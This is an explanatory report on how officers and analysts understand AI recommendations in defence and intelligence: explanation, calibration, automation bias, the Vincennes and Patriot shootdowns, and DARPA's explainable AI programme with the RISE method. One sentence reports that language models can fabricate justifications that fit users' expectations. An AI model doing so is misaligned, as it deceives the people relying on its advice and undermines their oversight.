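# Human understanding of AI recommendations in defence and intelligence

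## What it means to understand a machine recommendation

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to search imagery, pick out possible targets, rank courses of action and draft assessments. Some weapons also select and attack targets on their own. Officers, lawyers and officials disagree about how much the people who act on these outputs need to understand. Many hold that nobody should act on a recommendation without knowing its basis, while others think good test results are enough. They disagree partly about what "understanding" means, since the word covers several kinds of knowledge that different people need at different times.

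In a hypothetical case, a program that combines drone video with intercepted radio traffic marks a two-storey building on the edge of a town as a command post, with 87% confidence. An analyst wants to know what in the video or radio traffic led the program to mark the building. The commander who may order a strike asks how often the program is right about similar buildings in similar towns. A lawyer asks which images and intercepts the program relied on and how old they are. Months later, if the building turns out to have been something else, an investigator asks what each of these people could see at the time and what they should have noticed.

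### Three kinds of understanding

The analyst is asking for a case-level explanation of why the system produced one particular output. The commander wants a system-level understanding of what the system does, what data it uses, how often it errs and under which conditions. The lawyer is asking about provenance, meaning which sources and data an output rests on and how old they are. The investigator needs all of this as it stood at the time, including the software version, and will get it only if somebody kept a record.

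A person can have any one of these without the others. The commander may have a test report with error rates broken down by terrain and season, and still not know why the program marked this building. The analyst may see a display that highlights two antennas and a row of parked vehicles, and find that sensible, without knowing that the program marks a third of all farm depots the same way. Both may be satisfied with what they know, yet be unaware that the pictures are five months old and that the headquarters moved out in the spring.

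Writers on military AI make similar distinctions in different terms. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, separates predictable systems, which do what people expect, from understandable ones, which do so for intelligible reasons. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, distinguishes knowing when a weapon will work from knowing why it picks the targets it does. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, want commanders to ask mostly system-level questions, such as whether the system has a well-defined purpose and whether its training data support its conclusions. In their example, software trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. A commander who knows this has good reason to doubt an output even without an explanation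 of it.

Provenance is harder to supply when software merges several kinds of data into one answer. The mark on the building might come almost entirely from the radio traffic, with the video adding nothing, and the 87% would look the same. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to show the system's assessment of each source separately. Their 240 participants judged used-car prices with the help of a system that assessed both photographs and specifications. When the two assessments agreed, seeing them made people follow the advice more often, although the advice was, by design, right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. When the two disagreed, seeing the conflict had no effect.

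Used cars are very different from military targets, and outside the experiment, agreement between independent sources is usually some evidence that they are right. But if the drone and the radio receiver were both pointed at this building because of one informant's tip, they are not fully independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Why there is no rule to read

The analyst's question is the hardest to answer because of how engineers build the software. Older systems often ran on rules written by people, and Wood points out that many weapons now in service still do. Close-in missile defences, for example, classify an object as a threat mainly by its speed and heading. Anyone can read a rule like that and check whether it suits the situation.

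A neural network, the kind of program behind most current image recognition, contains no hand-written rule that command posts have antennas. It performs a long series of calculations on a picture, which enters as a grid of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers by stored values called weights, combines the results and passes them on. The last layer gives a score to every label on a list that includes "command post". To train the network, engineers feed in thousands of pictures that people have already labelled. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have raised the scores of the correct labels. After enough rounds, the network labels new pictures well.

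This is different from secrecy, because an engineer with full access could print every weight, redo the whole calculation for this building, and arrive at the same 87% without learning the reason for it. The engineer would still not know which real-world patterns the network has encoded, which is the gap described in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026). Some of these patterns are odd. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which image models identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, and elephants by the texture of the hide more than by the shape. A network could do well on command posts because the labelled examples shared a season or a camera angle, and it would then pass any test whose images had the same feature.

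Interpretability researchers try to work out what networks have learned. Single neurons, the small units that make up a layer, are the natural place to start, but Sharkey and colleagues report that they tend to respond to several unrelated things. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) later found that researchers can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire. However, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic had shifted away from its long-term aim of fully explaining networks, towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. None of this work yet gives an analyst a dependable explanation of why a system marked a particular building.

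The analyst may get an explanation from explainable AI, a family of methods meant to explain individual outputs or give users a usable picture of how a model behaves. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a large programme on these methods from 2017 to 2021. One common kind colours the parts of an image that seem to have mattered most. The concern with all of them is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several popular methods can produce plausible-looking explanations even for untrained networks with random weights. An analyst therefore cannot tell by looking whether the highlighted antennas drove the score or whether the method would highlight antennas in any picture that contained them. Probasco and colleagues warn of a similar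 problem with language models, which can fabricate justifications that fit the user's expectations.

### What the 87% means

A system that reports 87% confidence is not guaranteed to be right 87 times out of 100. The last step in a typical network rescales the scores to be positive and add up to one, which makes them look like probabilities. Training keeps pushing the score of the correct label towards 1, even when the network already labels a picture correctly. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that score, so a correctly labelled picture incurs a penalty of 0.14 at a score of 0.87 and 0.01 at a score of 0.99. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists this among the causes of overconfidence, and adds that some other kinds of model produce scores that are not probabilities in any sense.

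Only a comparison with outcomes can turn the score into a rate. Suppose the program scored 200 buildings at about 87% over a year, and ground teams later confirmed 120 of them as command posts. Then a score of 87 has in practice meant 60. A system is calibrated when the two numbers match at every level:

P(correct | score = *p*) = *p*

A common summary, the expected calibration error, groups outputs into bands by score and averages the gap between each band's average score and the share that were right, giving more weight to bands with more outputs. This average can hide large errors in the scores a commander would act on. Suppose the program also scored 800 buildings at about 55%, and 55% of those were command posts. The error for the whole set is 0.2 × 0.27, or about 0.05, which looks small even though the scores high enough to act on are 27 points too high.

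Engineers can correct confidence scores against past outcomes. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) does this for a network that detects vehicles in images and whose raw scores were badly off. But a correction fitted in one set of conditions may fail in another. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial classification tasks, then added simulated cloud. Average accuracy fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.34 under moderate cloud and 0.15 under the heaviest, and the models stayed overconfident throughout. A standard correction fitted on clean images could not make up for this, and neither could passing the least confident outputs to a human, because the wrong answers were confident too. A person who looked at the picture would at least have seen the cloud, but someone who saw only the score would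 not. The researchers also checked 152 papers presenting models of this kind and found no calibration measurement in any of them.

Military users also have difficulty finding out whether a recommendation was right. Rubble does not always show what a building was used for, and ground teams seldom visit the buildings that a program did not flag.

Wording can help a little. Probasco and colleagues compare a display reading "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with one stating that unrest followed in 90% of the past cases where analysts had observed the same indicators. The second wording directs the reader to whether those past cases resemble the present one. Even a calibrated score is accurate only on average. If one building in twenty in a town is a command post, a program that gives every building a score of 5% is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which buildings are command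 posts.

### Following and rejecting advice

Whatever people understand about a recommendation, they either act on it or they don't, and it is either right or wrong. This gives four possible outcomes. The names in the table are close to those that Mishra and colleagues use.

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct adherence: the building is a command post, and the commander treats it as one | Detrimental override: the commander dismisses a real command post |
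| **The advice is wrong** | Detrimental adherence: the commander treats some other building as a command post | Corrective override: someone spots the mistake in time |

Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, which leads to detrimental adherence. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides it into errors of commission, where people act on wrong guidance, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because the machine raised no alert. Errors of omission fit the table only if the absence of an alert counts as advice, as it probably does for a tired watch officer. Algorithm aversion is relying on a machine less than its accuracy warrants, which leads to detrimental overrides. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches the system's accuracy in the given situation. Experiments can measure how often soldiers rely on a machine too much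 or too little.

A single bad outcome does not establish either bias. Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right. A commander who follows all of them makes 90 correct decisions and acts on 10 wrong recommendations. A more sceptical commander rejects 20, of which 8 were wrong and 12 were right. This commander makes only 86 correct decisions but acts on just 2 wrong recommendations, and that reduction may matter far more if the action is an airstrike. Despite the better total, the first commander's reliance does not meet the definition of appropriate reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

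An analyst who already believed the building was a command post, and then saw the program agree, has not necessarily relied on the program. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts only the cases where the person's first judgement and the machine's advice differed and one of them was right. People rarely write down their first judgement outside a laboratory, which makes it hard for an investigator to tell whether they relied on the machine.

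### Systems that advise and weapons that engage

The program in the example is a decision-support system, which is software that analyses data and recommends a target, an assessment or a course of action for a person to accept or reject. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It need not involve AI, and some definitions include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, say the main difference is how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that wrongly identifies a civilian as a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake in a decision-support system does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it.

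Which kind of understanding is useful depends on whether a person can review the system's output before it takes effect. An analyst using a decision-support system has at least a brief chance to read an explanation or check the date on an image. The operator of an unsupervised autonomous weapon has no such chance by the time the weapon picks a target, so they have to learn whatever they need to know about its behaviour before activating it. The same system can sometimes work either way. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system, which has a manual mode, where the operator decides whether to fire, and an automatic mode, where the system engages on its own.

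### Four reasons for the demand

People who insist on understanding a machine's recommendation usually have one or more of four purposes. The most immediate is catching errors, since someone who can see what an output is based on may notice that it is based on the wrong thing. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether good test results are enough if a system might be reaching right answers for wrong reasons.

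Another purpose is to win users' trust. Officers may ignore a tool they cannot understand, and then the armed forces that bought it gain nothing from it.

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, places the duty to verify targets on people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the United Nations in 2025 that the humans who use a system must comply with the law and remain accountable for the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out.

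The fourth purpose is to assign blame afterwards. Boothby writes that people can identify, understand and learn from a person's mistake, but with an AI system it may be impossible to find out in time, or at all, what went wrong.

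## Automated air defence: the Aegis and Patriot shootdowns

Air defence crews were using machines that could pick and attack targets on their own long before the armed forces used neural networks. The US Navy's Aegis system connects a warship's radar to its computers and missiles, and the US Army's Patriot does a similar job on land. Both classify aircraft and missiles using hand-written rules about speed, course, position and radio replies. Yet in 1988 an Aegis cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, and in 2003 Patriot batteries in the Iraq war shot down two jets from their own side.

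Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) found in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that Aegis and Patriot have very similar settings. At the lowest setting, a person labels each radar track (the computer's record of one moving object) as friendly, unknown or hostile. Higher settings let the computer label tracks and pick out threats, but a person still has to fire. At the highest setting, the computer fires unless somebody stops it.

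### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai. The flight was 27 minutes late and left from an airfield that Iran's air force shared with civil airlines. About three minutes after takeoff, one of the ship's guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep another gun pointed at the boats, and books and loose equipment slid off the desks in the control room.

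The ship's computers recorded its sensor data on tape, second by second. Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, compared the tapes with what the crew remembered.

| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away, answering with a code that any aircraft can use | An operator labels it "unknown-assumed enemy" |
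| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The captain plans to fire at 20 miles. An officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge him |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire. One operator reports that the aircraft is descending |
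| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | The captain's air-warfare officer hears repeated reports of a descent |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The captain turns the firing key, and two missiles leave the ship |

The F-14 report probably came from a quirk of the equipment. Aircraft carry a transponder, a radio that answers coded queries from a radar. Both civil and military aircraft send Mode III replies, but only military aircraft send Mode II. The supervisor selected the airliner's track over the airfield and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. As the airliner flew on, the separate box on which he read transponder replies kept monitoring the spot where he had first selected the track. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the Mode II reply, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The main Aegis computers never attached a Mode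 II reply to the airliner.

The crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code. A crew member, not the computer, added the label "F-14" next to the track on one of the large screens that the captain and his senior officers watched.

The large screens could not show altitude as it changed. The correct altitude appeared only on a small readout at each console. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began repeatedly announcing that it was descending, and the air-warfare officer passed this on to the captain without looking at the readout in front of him. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure of what is happening distort new information to fit. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have confused altitude, which was rising, with range, which was falling. One supervisor remembered an altitude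 of 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

Captain Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire. General Crist, who reviewed the report as head of US Central Command, judged that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, because he was busy with the gunboats until the aircraft came within ten miles. Rogers had already rejected advice to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, because the ship had detected no fighter radar. The public version of the report omits the section on Aegis's automatic settings, but the firing key shows that a person authorised this launch.

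### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

The Navy's investigation does not support the claim, made by Kahn and colleagues and in many other accounts, that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew failed to recognise this. In his endorsement of the investigation's report, Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". People had to judge that themselves, and the radar operators could not even tell how large the aircraft was.

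Aegis had an accurate altitude and a Mode III code for the aircraft. Both fitted an airliner climbing out on its normal route, but neither ruled out a fighter, since Iranian military aircraft had used every type of code and sometimes followed airline routes. The crew therefore acted against correct data, but they had no correct identification to ignore.

The reviewers disagreed about whether correct data would have prevented the shootdown. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the ship's computers, he might not have fired. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because an unidentified aircraft that kept closing and did not respond to warnings would have stayed "assumed hostile" whatever its altitude. The response aboard the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, is some evidence against Crowe's view. Its captain watched the same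 aircraft climb and judged it no threat, and some of his crew took it for a pilgrim flight. His decision was easier, though, because the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

Fogarty found no negligence and recommended no discipline. Crist sent the air-warfare officer a letter of censure for passing on reports he had not checked, but the Secretary of Defense withdrew it on Crowe's advice.

The tapes mattered a good deal for accountability. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor. Both statements were false, and without the recordings investigators would have had mostly the crew's memories to check them against. But nobody could extract data from the display system, so Fogarty could not establish what Rogers and his closest advisers had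 called up on their own consoles.

### Patriot in 2003

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit by mistake. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use this mode.

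In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step. The Army was very pleased with the results. Hawley warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that crews would trust the automation too much. The Army later cut crews' training and experience, and Kahn and colleagues note that by 2002 its guidance made automatic engagement the default.

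On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A symbol on a Patriot crew's screen marked it as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew queried its transponder and got no answer. With about a minute to decide, they fired, killing both airmen.

The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found eight contributory factors. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not indicate. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler query that all coalition aircraft could answer. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had limited information about nearby air traffic. The computer's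 criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were based on weapons from all over the world, and were broad enough that a jet descending to land could meet them. The US Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the mistaken shootdown to the transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement.

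The battery's operating mode is less clear. The British summary calls the battery "autonomous", but this means that it had no link with headquarters. The summary also describes the crew as launching the missile. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed the shot in semi-automatic mode.

By Hawley's account, the second shootdown did involve automatic firing. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted an extra check before any launch, so they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and instead hit a US Navy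 F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley does not say how long the officer had to decide, but Army guidance quoted by Kahn and colleagues describes the time for such decisions as very limited.

According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the military investigation instead concluded that two batteries had mistaken the jet itself for a missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures. The public summary did not explain why the batteries made the mistake. A Washington Post story in the AI Incident Database adds that the findings took more than 20 months to come out. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

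The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole war and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine threatening ballistic missiles and stopped at least eight. The board also found three shortfalls: transponder queries worked very poorly, links between air defence systems were weak, and Patriot's operating approach was largely automatic and badly suited to this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriot engaged.

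Patriot crews made 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly jets, so about 18% were against the wrong target. Dividing the same two wrongful shootdowns by 41,000 sorties gives an error rate of one in 20,500, which sounds excellent but can mislead a commander. A crew deciding whether to trust the symbol on the screen needs something much closer to the 18% figure.

### Was opacity the problem?

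The Patriot shootdowns fit the definition of automation bias fairly well, because people accepted a machine's wrong classification. Kahn and colleagues treat the Vincennes as the opposite case, a bias against the machine, and contrast a Navy that favoured human decisions with an Army that favoured the system's. The contrast is useful, but the Vincennes is an awkward example. Aegis made no recommendation for the crew to reject, and the officers who accepted the false report of a descent did so without looking at the readout. Some of the evidence for the Navy's scepticism also comes from a training manual dated 1991, three years after the shootdown.

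Rogers needed to know that the military code came from a unit still receiving signals from the airfield, and that the main computers had never linked the code to this aircraft. An explanation of how Aegis produced its results would have been little help to him. The supervisor could have worked out both facts if he had understood his equipment well enough, and Fogarty recommended a review of how the Navy trained people to use it.

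The Tornado is a better test, because the computer did reach a conclusion and the crew did not see how. MIT Technology Review describes Patriot's conclusions appearing to operators as icons on a screen. Engineers could read the rules behind those conclusions, but in that minute the crew could no more see them than they could have seen the weights of a neural network. An explanation might have told the crew that the object was descending towards them and had not answered a query. That explanation would have been faithful, and a crew trained to trust the system could easily have found it convincing. It would have been more useful to know that the system's criteria were broad enough to match a landing aircraft and that transponder queries commonly failed. The Army knew about the second problem. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army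 briefing which said that past exercises had shown too few positive identifications.

In the F/A-18 shootdown, the officer either did not know or did not remember that his "ready" order would make the system fire in automatic mode. An explanation of why the computer classified the aircraft as a missile would not have told him this.

Opacity played a part in at most one of the three shootdowns, and even there an explanation of the system's output in that case might not have helped. Opacity could still be harmful in newer systems. After the Tornado shootdown, investigators could compare the aircraft's flight with written criteria and identify which were too broad, but with a neural network they might find no criterion to correct.

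Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems, not operator problems, and that the conditions for oversight are largely set once a system is fielded. Much of the evidence from these shootdowns supports that, including the Aegis receiver that kept picking up signals from the wrong place and Patriot's nearly all-or-nothing automatic mode. But the order to train crews to trust Patriot was not a design decision, and the Army could have reversed it at any time. Hawley, who worked with Patriot for decades, thinks the technology may be the easiest part to fix.

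### What changed in training and doctrine

After the Vincennes shootdown, Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the transponder box follow the selected aircraft. He also wanted crews to train in simulated airspace full of airliners, because their tools and habits came from open-ocean operations. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Defense Secretary promised psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays.

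These measures did not end such accidents. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many problems, some of them systemic.

After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force stopped batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave crews no time to ask for permission, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar limits were still in force. The Defense Science Board later called for more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

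The Army also came to accept that the system could be wrong. It added oversight to engagement decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and it still reassigned people before they became experts. In later tests, crews made similar mistakes when events didn't follow the script.

Hawley doubts that more training alone can solve this. He quotes a general's description of the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and says people are very poor at watching a machine for long periods and then stepping in correctly. In his experience, developers could claim to meet the US requirement for "positive human control" by putting anyone at all at the console.

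### Drones that home in by themselves in Ukraine

The attack drones used in Ukraine divide the work between pilot and software differently. A pilot usually steers a small drone by watching video from its camera, but jamming or low ground can cut the link just before impact. Some drones therefore carry a computer that takes over for the last stretch. The pilot finds a vehicle on the screen and locks on to it, and the software follows that part of the picture from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the link is cut.

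In this arrangement, the pilot identifies the target and the software only tracks it. This avoids the difficulty in the Tornado shootdown, because the pilot has seen the object and not just a symbol for it. Pilots can still misread a poor picture, and they need to know when the software tends to lose its target or switch to something similar nearby, for example in smoke or among parked vehicles. If the link is lost, they cannot see this happen or stop it.

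Software may also recognise types of object and choose the target itself after the pilot has lost contact. In that case, the pilot decides where and when to send the drone and which types of object it may attack, and must judge before launch what else in the area the software could mistake for a permitted target.

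## DARPA's explainable AI programme, 2017 to 2021

In August 2016, DARPA asked researchers for AI systems that could give people a good idea of how the software behaves. A pilot needs this, for example, to judge before launch what a drone's software might mistake for a target. The call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes a four-year programme to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI.

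DARPA had two users in mind. One was an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from software that searches large amounts of data. The analyst has to weed out false alarms, notice when the software's accuracy drifts, and decide whether each item supports or contradicts a hypothesis. The other was a test operator who tests a new autonomous system and decides how to use it in future missions, including some its designers never planned for. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the second user as someone who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route. Gunning, who managed the programme at the time, said in AFCEA's *AI, Please Explain Yourself* that the operator would want a debrief when the vehicle came back on why it had succeeded, failed or turned around.

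The analyst can set an item aside and return to it, and the operator reads the explanation after the mission is over, so neither is deciding whether to fire within the next minute. Even a complete success would therefore have shown little about what a Patriot crew could do with an explanation.

Eleven teams from universities and companies built the systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

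### Accuracy and explainability

DARPA wanted new methods because it saw a tension between a system's accuracy and how well people could understand it. Early AI programs reasoned with rules written by people and could print out each step of their reasoning, but they were expensive to build and failed when the world did not fit the rules. Machine learning worked much better, but the best methods were usually the hardest to explain.

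The usual example of a readable method is a decision tree, a branching series of questions that anyone can follow. The first question might be whether a building has antennas on the roof and, if so, the next might be whether more than five vehicles are parked outside. Answering these questions from an image requires finding the antennas and vehicles in a grid of numbers, which neural networks do much better than decision trees. There is therefore a real tension between readability and accuracy for images. It is less obvious for data that arrive in readable form, such as an aircraft's speed and altitude.

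Gunning and Aha illustrated the trade-off between accuracy and explainability with a graph that placed neural networks at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end. They called the graph "notional", meaning that it did not plot measurements, so it is not evidence that an explainable system must be less accurate.

The teams tried three approaches. Some changed neural networks so that people could name what the internal parts responded to, and others used models that are easier to understand. A third group left the model unchanged and experimented on it from outside. This last approach preserves the model's accuracy, but the explanation is a separate estimate of what the model did, and the estimate can be wrong.

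One result from the programme also counts against a strict trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Matt Turek, who had by then taken over as programme manager, reported on a technique called Guided Zoom in a 2021 slide presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. It uses an explanation method to find the part of a picture behind a network's first answer, compares that part with the evidence the network learned from in training, and can then correct the answer. Accuracy rose from 87.5% to 88.9% on pictures of similar aircraft types and from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds. These gains are small, but they came from adding an explanation method and did not depend on a person reading the explanation.

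### How to judge an explanation

DARPA's call described measuring the effectiveness of explanations as a research problem in its own right. Gunning and Aha list several measures, including the four below. The examples apply them to the program that marked a building as a command post.

| Measure | What the evaluators wanted to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Do users find the explanation complete and useful? | The analyst likes seeing the antennas highlighted |
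| Mental model | Do users understand the system well enough to predict its behaviour? | The analyst can predict which buildings the program will mark |
| Task performance | Do users do their own job better? | The analyst catches more wrong marks without dismissing more correct ones |
| Appropriate trust | Do users know when to rely on the system? | The analyst follows the program in open country and double-checks it in towns |

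The teams' experiments compared people who saw explanations with people who used the same system without them. Other participants saw partial explanations or used an ordinary system that could not produce explanations. The same-system comparison matters because a team that built both a new model and a new display might otherwise credit the explanations with an improvement that came from the model.

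Satisfaction is the easiest of these to measure and probably the least useful. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (AIhub, 2023) describes a study in which people matched research papers with suitable reviewers. Most of those who saw highlights from popular explanation methods believed the highlights helped, yet they made worse decisions. An armed force that asked only whether its analysts liked the explanations could buy a tool that made their decisions worse.

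Predicting the system's behaviour is a stricter test, but Hamid, Dodge and colleagues warn that the traditional ways of scoring it can mislead. For example, if an agent rates two moves almost equally, a person who predicts the second-best one scores zero despite understanding the agent quite well.

### How RISE explains a classifier

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), partly funded by the DARPA programme, introduced a method of experimenting on image classifiers without examining their internal workings. The method hides random parts of a picture thousands of times, records the classifier's score each time, and works out which parts tended to be visible when the score was high. It shows the result as a coloured map of the picture, known as a saliency map.

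To make one mask, the software draws a seven-by-seven grid and keeps or hides each cell at random. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the picture, softening the edges, and shifts it by a random number of pixels. The software blacks out the hidden parts of the picture and runs the classifier on what is left. The method uses a grid because hiding single pixels independently would need far more masks, and such small changes can make a classifier's score vary widely. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per picture for one network and 8,000 for another.

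The importance *S* of a pixel λ is then

S(λ) ≈ [ f(I ⊙ M₁) · M₁(λ) + … + f(I ⊙ M_N) · M_N(λ) ] / (N · E[M])

*I* is the picture, M₁ to M_N are the masks, and f(I ⊙ M₁) is the classifier's score for the picture under the first mask. M₁(λ) is 1 if that mask leaves pixel λ visible, 0 if it hides it, and in between along the soft edges. *N* is the number of masks, and E[M] is the average share of masks that leave a pixel visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, apart from the soft edges, the formula gives the average score when the pixel is visible.

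Suppose the picture of the building has only four parts, and each mask leaves two of them visible. There are six such masks.

| Visible parts | Score for "command post" |
|---|---|
| Antennas and vehicles | 0.80 |
| Antennas and roof | 0.30 |
| Antennas and field | 0.20 |
| Vehicles and roof | 0.70 |
| Vehicles and field | 0.60 |
| Roof and field | 0.10 |

Each part is visible in half of the masks, so the formula divides by 6 × 0.5 = 3. The antennas get (0.80 + 0.30 + 0.20) / 3, or 0.43. The vehicles get 0.70, the roof 0.37 and the field 0.30. An analyst who had assumed that the model recognised the building by its antennas would learn that the parked vehicles mattered more, and might worry that the model would mistake farm depots with rows of tractors for the same kind of building.

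A map like this can still leave out something the analyst needs to know. Suppose two programs each give an image a score of either 0.90 or 0.10. The first gives 0.90 only when antennas and vehicles are both visible, and the second gives 0.90 when either is visible. On the first program's map, antennas and vehicles get 0.37 each and the other parts get 0.10. On the second's, antennas and vehicles get 0.90 each and the other parts get 0.63. The gap is 0.27 in both cases, so a display that stretches its colours from the lowest value to the highest would show the same map for both. But only the second program would mark a depot that had tractors and no antennas.

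A saliency map also doesn't explain why a part of an image mattered. Petsiuk and colleagues applied RISE to a network that had wrongly labelled a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map showed that the label was based on a black sheep. They suggested that the training pictures might have contained few black sheep. That was a sensible guess, but someone would have to check the training pictures to confirm it.

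Researchers often judged a saliency map by checking whether its brightest spot fell inside a box that a person had drawn around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that a network may recognise a car partly by the road, and that this check would penalise a map that correctly showed this. They proposed removing pixels in order of importance and measuring how quickly the network's score for the object falls, or adding them to a blurred picture and measuring how quickly it rises. On the removal test, where lower is better, their method, RISE, scored 0.108 on one network against 0.123 for Grad-CAM, which needs access to the network's internals. On the addition test, where higher is better, RISE scored 0.727 against 0.677.

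These tests come closer to measuring faithfulness, but they share a weakness with RISE. A half-blacked-out photograph looks unlike anything in the training data, and the network may react to the blacking-out. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval patch that a classifier takes for a balloon. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) cites research concluding that measures of faithfulness are unreliable.

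RISE is also slow, because explaining one picture with 8,000 masks requires running the network 8,000 times, and some of its maps are noisy. But it works on any classifier, and researchers still use it as a neutral point of comparison, for example in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026).

### Replaying an agent's decisions

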